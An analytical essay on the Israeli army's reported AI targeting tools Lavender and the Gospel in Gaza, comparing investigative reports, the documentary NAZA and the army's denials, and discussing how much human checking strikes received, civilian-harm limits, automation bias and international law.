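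In that reply the army said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that what the reporters called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of terrorist organisations. According to the army, the database was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and analysts had to verify that each target met the definitions in international law and the army's further restrictions.

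The army said it assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each target individually, not by category, and did not strike when the harm would be excessive. It said commanders made that judgement using the information available before the strike. It also said it considered civilians when choosing munitions. According to the army, unguided bombs were standard in developed militaries, Israeli aircraft calculated precise release points for them, and a clear majority of the munitions used were guided. The army said members of armed groups were lawful targets and its legal policy on this had not changed during the war. It repeated its accusation that Hamas hides among civilians and denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

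Abraham's six sources, like those for the Gospel article, partly agreed with the army about Hamas. But they said the army often bombed suspects in homes where no military activity was taking place.

### Is Lavender a database?

In February 2023, eight months before the war, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre spoke at Tel Aviv University under the name "Colonel Yoav". The Guardian reported on a recording of the talk in April 2024, and Abraham obtained footage and slides. Israeli news outlets had covered the talk at the time, so it is known independently of Abraham's anonymous sources.

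Yoav said his unit had used AI in the May 2021 war to find commanders of Hamas missile squads, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The Jerusalem Post reported that his method was to start with a known group, work out its members' close contacts, calculate relevant features and rank the results. He said new digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets in that war, work that had at times taken almost a year. NPR's estimate of about 200 Gospel targets in 2021 may refer to the same targets.

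Human Rights Watch identified the technique as "positive unlabeled learning". The algorithm takes people the army has labelled as militants and searches a much larger, unlabelled group for people who resemble them. Because the training data includes no confirmed civilians, it is hard to measure how often such a system flags civilians by mistake. Human Rights Watch believes that Yoav was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

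The talk is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, because ranking people by their likeness to known militants and choosing a cut-off is prediction in the ordinary sense. In its statement to The Guardian, the army did not explain the discrepancy by saying that the tool only suggests names or was no longer in use by 2024. Still, Yoav does not call the tool Lavender in the published accounts, and he insisted that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". He was also speaking before the war, so the talk can't confirm the 37,000 names, the 20-second check or the strikes on homes.

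The New York Times published the fullest outside check, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, on 26 December 2024. Kingsley (2024) and several colleagues reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Their findings on this point favour the army's wording, since sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender as one of several databases that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. The article does not mention scores.

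Both descriptions could be true if one program scored people, Lavender stored the results, and officers used the name for both, but nobody has confirmed this. In the current version of its longer account, published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" but says the Gospel suggests objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation". The army acknowledges having software that estimates which buildings are more likely to be military, but denies having an AI system that does the same for people.

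### How much checking did officers do?

The army's account mostly describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources described what they did. According to the IDF, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that a person's presence in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack.

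At least eight officers told Kingsley and colleagues that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing by Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender.

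This is the best support for Abraham's central claim, though some of the three may also have spoken to him. It suggests that he described the practice of some units, not the whole army. The Times article does not mention the 20 seconds or the 90% sample. Abraham does not quote a written order that allowed officers to adopt the list, so it is still unclear whether the high command authorised the shortcut or let it spread.

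Years before 7 October, a fierce dispute began at the top of the army over the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald.

### Homes and the limits on civilian deaths

The army's denial is narrower than the accusation because it rejects only a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Abraham reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people and preferred to attack them at home, where they were easier to find, but not that it had killed tens of thousands of them there. The denial could therefore be true even if the army usually struck its targets at home.

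According to Kingsley, the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Officers could now bomb a junior militant at home with his relatives, rather than only when he was outside alone. The order supports the claim that such strikes were allowed, but doesn't show that homes were the "first option", as one of Abraham's sources said. According to UN figures in Abraham's article, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. These figures show how often relatives died in the same war, but not why the army hit each house.

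The two investigations give similar limits on civilian deaths, with some differences in timing:

| Period or target | Abraham's sources | Kingsley |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | none for low-ranking militants | often none, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
| First week | 15 or 20 for a junior militant | 20 |
| Rest of October 2023 | down to 5, then up again | 20 |
| From 5 November 2023 | lower at some later date | special permission above 10 for low-ranking militants posing no imminent threat |
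| Senior commanders | more than 100 on several occasions | more than 100 on a few occasions |

The Times reporters confirmed the military orders with officers who knew their content, so the evidence for the limit of 20 no longer depends on Abraham's witnesses. The army set that limit about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's list. Another order, on 8 October, allowed all strikes combined to endanger no more than 500 civilians a day, but the army removed that cap two days later. In response to the Times's findings, the army acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said it had followed the law.

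The Cipher Brief essay accepts that the limits rose, but argues that they determine how senior an officer must be to approve a strike and are not quotas. An officer with authority to risk 20 lives must still judge whether the target is worth the expected harm. This is a sound account of how such limits should work, though the essay draws partly on briefings the Israeli army gave to visiting retired American commanders. A., who served in a target operation room, told Abraham that officers skipped this judgement: "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist." The written limits cannot show which account is right about the strikes on junior militants.

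Even a careful officer needed a realistic estimate of how many people were in the house. Both investigations describe the same shortcut, which 17 soldiers and officials confirmed to Kingsley and colleagues. The army reduced a building's pre-war population by the share of residents who seemed to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, it counted a household of ten as five. The method did not count relatives who had moved in.

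On 16 November 2023 the army bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. If three-quarters of the neighbourhood had left, the formula officers used to estimate the number of people in suspects' homes would have given four occupants. There were 52, according to two surviving brothers, and at least 42 of them died. The army said its target was a tunnel, so this was not a strike on a man marked by Lavender.

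Sometimes the target had left by the time the bomb fell. A source told Abraham about a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but left with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Kingsley describes a mid-November strike on a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. The strike killed two women, and the money changer survived because he had left.

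## The film NAZA and the dispute over human approval of strikes

Abraham and Rachel Szor, one of his co-directors on *No Other Land*, presented the testimony in *NAZA*, an 80-minute documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The Guardian and James Wilson produced it, with Jonathan Glazer, the director of *The Zone of Interest*, as executive producer. The film premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize two days later.

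In *NAZA*, twenty-four Israeli military insiders, most of them intelligence officers, speak on Tel Aviv rooftops at night, with their faces and voices digitally altered. Bahr (2026) reports in *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* that the directors asked them to describe and sketch what they had done. The insiders say the army used AI to identify suspected Hamas members and bombed the suspects' homes, often knowing that families were inside.

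A review in Time Out mentions a program that searched a 12-year-old's hacked phone for words such as "daddy" and "home". Abraham's Lavender article had described tracking the suspect's own phone, which misleads the army if he has given it to someone else. The child's words are better evidence that the father is home, but they also show that the child may be with him.

+972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), an essay by the directors published on the day of the premiere, calls the mass killing of civilians "premeditated, calculated, and intentional" and notes that a UN commission and leading human rights groups have described it as a genocide. It quotes an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their lives at home, and who then cleared the strikes: "You understand that the objective is to destroy." His account is stronger evidence of what he knew than of what the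 high command intended. The difference matters legally because a commander may foresee civilian deaths in a lawful attack but may not aim at civilians.

### New testimony and old

The film builds on articles that +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published between 2023 and 2025. The directors write that they found some of the soldiers' testimonies so urgent that they published them in those articles almost immediately. Someone who describes Lavender in the film much as the 2024 article did may therefore have been a source for that article, in which case their testimony in the film would not be independent confirmation.

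The essay does not give the number of the film's witnesses who had already appeared in print. The Gospel article had seven sources and the Lavender article six, so at least 11 of the witnesses were not sources for either, though some may have been sources for the magazine's other investigations. Szor did not present the film as new revelations. She told reporters in Venice that it was different to hear the people who designed and operated the systems talk about them on camera.

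Lazari reported in the Israeli daily Maariv that on 1 October the Guardian called the army's description of the 24 as junior officers false, and said the investigation also rested on classified documents and more than 100 sources in all. Documents that covered the film's main claims would support them much better than further anonymous interviews. But O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, a critique for the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, objects that the newspaper has published very little of its evidence.

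### The army's reply

The IDF responded the day after the premiere. Its statement, quoted at length by Jaffa (2026), in *Gaza documentary that received ‘longest ever Venice ovation’*, made four main points:

- Nobody can verify who the witnesses are, whether they served in the IDF or whether they took part in what they describe.
- Some of their claims concern national and military strategy, which junior soldiers would not know about. Others concern situations in which intelligence soldiers "by definition would not have been involved".
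- The witnesses are not lawyers and misuse legal terms, for example by calling unintended harm from lawful attacks deliberate or part of a "genocide".
- "Human personnel only" select and approve strikes, not artificial intelligence.

The army has since weakened its first point, that it could not tell whether the interviewees had served, by claiming to know what role they had. On 24 September a military official said that all of them had served in the first of seven stages of targeting, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official may have inferred their roles from their statements, but had not seen the full film and was relying on press coverage and accounts from people who had attended screenings.

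The second point is stronger. The official said an analyst might record a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, without knowing that planners had later changed the weapon or the timing, or received newer evacuation data. This is a good reason to doubt an analyst's account of what commanders finally approved, but a much weaker reason to doubt his account of his own work, such as how he checked a name. Also, not all of Abraham's earlier sources were analysts. One had served in a target operation room.

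The sharpest factual dispute is over one witness's claim that he received approval to kill up to 500 people in a strike on a single Hamas member. The IDF replied that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill "500 civilians or anything close to that number", according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The official's theory that 500 was an early estimate, reduced at later stages, doesn't fit the witness's claim that he received approval. But 500 is far above any figure with independent support. Abraham's highest earlier figure was about 300, and the New York Times inquiry found only that the army had accepted more than 100 on a few occasions.

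The lower limits are better supported. A witness in the film gives them as 20 civilians for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander, and the figure of 20 matches the order that the New York Times found. The IDF said its directives had never granted "automatic authorization" for a fixed number, and the official suggested, much as The Cipher Brief had argued, that the witness had mistaken an approval threshold for permission. The army and the witness disagree about whether officers treated 20 as the limit of their authority or as clearance to go ahead.

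The IDF also said that an evacuation warning never permits officers to disregard civilians who remain. That could be true even if officers badly undercounted those civilians. The formula that soldiers described to the New York Times produced such undercounts when displaced relatives had moved into a house.

According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the army also complained that the filmmakers had not asked it to respond to their allegations beforehand and had refused to give it a copy of the film. It said the film gives no targets, dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. This objection is fair for new claims such as the 500, but carries less weight for Lavender and the Gospel, because Abraham had asked the army about both and printed its answers.

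### The reaction in Israel

Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, said the film deliberately distorted reality and put troops at risk. On 14 September he ordered a legal review and an inquiry into possible leaks (Ben Kimon, 2026, *‘Blood libel’: IDF chief orders legal review, classified leak probe*). The next day the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, said it was waiting for a formal request for help (Yehoshua, 2026, *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks*). The culture minister, Miki Zohar, accused the directors of treason and promised to have their citizenship revoked.

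Netanyahu called the film part of a wave of "global antisemitic incitement", and his opponents in the October elections condemned it too. All of these leading critics acknowledged they had not seen it, according to AP's *An Israeli documentary on the war in Gaza sets off a firestorm* (2026). In October, Netanyahu called on the head of the Shin Bet, the attorney general and Zamir to investigate the participants and pursue criminal charges, Israel National News' *Netanyahu demands investigation into participants in NAZA film* (2026) reported. The Guardian called Israel's reaction an "authoritarian response", according to Europa Press' *'The Guardian', coproductor de 'NAZA', critica la "respuesta autoritaria" de Israel* (2026).

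Netanyahu wanted charges of both criminal defamation and serious breaches of information security. The charges could apply to different statements, but they are hard to apply to the same one, since a soldier who invents a story has not leaked a secret. The threat of prosecution also makes the witnesses less likely to give their names, which the army says are needed to verify their accounts.

O'Donoghue, unlike the politicians, examined the film itself. She accuses it of leading questions, doubtful calculations and selective editing, including of remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog. Her most detailed example is a scene in which an intelligence operative says his unit looked for compromising information about Palestinians who had petitioned the International Criminal Court. Abraham asks whether he knows of cases that were withdrawn because of operations he took part in, and he replies,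 "Definitely." O'Donoghue points out that the film names no case, complainant or date. Because individuals can't bring cases at the court and can only send information to its prosecutor, usually in confidence, a withdrawn complaint might leave no public record. Without one, the operative's word is the only evidence that any complaint was withdrawn.

The Guardian defended its fact-checking a week before her article, and that defence concerned the film's sources, so it does not settle the complaint about editing. Viewers can now compare the Herzog excerpt with his full remarks. After a planned November release slipped, The Guardian put the film online for free on 7 December, and the IDF again disputed its allegations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). By then, according to the filmmakers, more than 1.6 million people had seen it in cinemas, none of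 them in Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza documentary NAZA to stream free online from December 7* reported that the filmmakers had offered it free to Israeli cinemas and none had accepted.

Zlochin (2026) argues in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that the film presents a system designed to minimise casualties as deliberate mass killing. The army similarly argues that international law requires it to estimate civilian harm. The law does require this, and an army that made no estimates would be behaving worse. But an estimate alone is not evidence of care or indifference, because that depends on what people decide to do with it.

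### What an approval has to involve

The IDF's claim that only people approve strikes is compatible with most of what Abraham's sources said. "When it comes to 'pressing the red button,' only a person can do it," a military official told Bahr. The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target did approve each one himself. The two sides disagree about what that person must know and do before approving a strike.

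The official who spoke to i24NEWS described the human part of the process in these stages:

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence analysis | Analysts | Gather and compare sources |
| 2. Verification | A separate intelligence officer | Checks the material and decides whether to designate a target |
| 3. Planning | Operational staff | Choose the weapon, timing and intended effect |
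| 4. Legal review | Independent military lawyers | Assess the plan, set conditions or send it back |
| 5. Command decision | Operational commanders | Weigh civilian harm against military advantage |
| 6. Real-time assessment | Not specified | Checks new surveillance before the strike |
| 7. Review | A separate unit | Assesses the outcome |

Not all seven stages check whether the army has the right man. The planners, the lawyers and the commander who weighs the harm mostly work from the identification they receive. If software has wrongly marked a civil defence worker, the best chance of catching the error is at stage two. Fresh surveillance at stage six might show children entering the building, but it will rarely show that a man isn't in Hamas.

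The official also said that the army does not use AI to produce lists of targets. But in a November 2023 statement, the army had said that the Gospel's "automatic tools" produced targets. The two statements are consistent only if "target" in the newer one means something a person has already designated, and anything before that is a recommendation. By that definition, AI could never select a target, no matter how little the person did.

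International law requires more than human approval of a strike. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also take feasible steps to limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Lawyers call these duties precaution. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Israel has not joined the protocol but accepts that the core of these rules binds it as customary law.

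None of this sets a minimum time or mentions computers. Twenty seconds could be enough for an officer to confirm a file that a colleague had spent two days checking, but not if nobody has looked at the evidence, as Abraham's sources described.

### Lawful aid or rubber stamp

Defenders of such systems can point out that commanders have never verified every target themselves. They rely on informants, maps and analysts, all of which can be wrong, and software is one more source. A program that compares phone records with other files may detect a contradiction that a tired analyst would miss. Since the law requires armies to do everything feasible to verify targets, an army that ignored such a program might be taking too little care. The procedures the IDF published in June 2024 fit this view, because they treat Lavender as a database for analysts and forbid attacks based on it alone.

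Evidence that people reject recommendations would strengthen the case. Defence sources told Ynetnews that reviewers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets because of proportionality or the possible presence of hostages, and that every officer in the process could halt a strike. But that figure shows little about how demanding the review is without the total number of targets reviewed. For example, 300 rejections would be 30% of 1,000 targets but only 1% of 30,000.

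Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that the army's tools may rely on faulty data and rough approximations, at the risk of breaching the rules on distinction and precaution. Under the rule of distinction, a person whose status is in doubt must be treated as a civilian. A high score is only a reason to investigate a man, so treating it as proof that he is not a civilian reverses that rule.

Misidentifying targets also distorts judgments of proportionality. Abraham's sources gave Lavender an error rate of 10%. In a hypothetical campaign with that error rate, an army bombs 1,000 homes, each with one suspect and five civilians, and kills everyone inside. In 100 of the strikes the suspect is not a militant, so the army kills 600 civilians, including the suspects, for no military gain. Those strikes may have looked as proportionate on paper as the other 900, which makes the problem hard to see when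 strikes are assessed one at a time.

Suchman's objection to the claim of precision also applies here: faster processing does not make the underlying judgement more accurate. Faster processing also gives officers more judgements to make. An officer who works ten hours a day can spend an hour on each of ten targets or six minutes on each of 100. If commanders want 100 targets a day, they have to accept less checking or assign ten times as many officers.

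### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. Officers can develop it without being lazy or trusting computers blindly. If a system is right nine times out of ten, an officer who always agrees with it will also be right nine times out of ten, and he will learn from experience that checking is mostly wasted effort. In war he may never learn about the mistakes, because the man is dead and nobody checks afterwards who he was. Pressure for more targets makes it even harder to disagree, since an officer has to justify a refusal but not an approval.

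Automation bias explains only part of what Abraham's sources described, because it affects people who could check a computer's output but don't. Officers whose only task was to confirm that the target was a man had no real chance to find other mistakes, however sceptical they were. Training them to distrust computers would have changed little unless their commanders had also given them the raw intelligence, time to read it and authority to say no.

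### Why the UN talks may miss these systems

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, without specifying its legal form, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had urged them to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

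The experts' working definition covers weapons that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. The Gospel and Lavender fall outside it because a person approves each strike. A ban on weapons without human control would not cover either system, and a 20-second check could satisfy a rule that requires only human approval.

Ordinary rules on attacks still apply to decision-support systems, but investigators need evidence to enforce them. A log showing only that an officer approved a strike would look the same whether the checking took two days or 20 seconds. A useful rule for these systems would require armies to record what the officer saw, how long he had and how often he refused.
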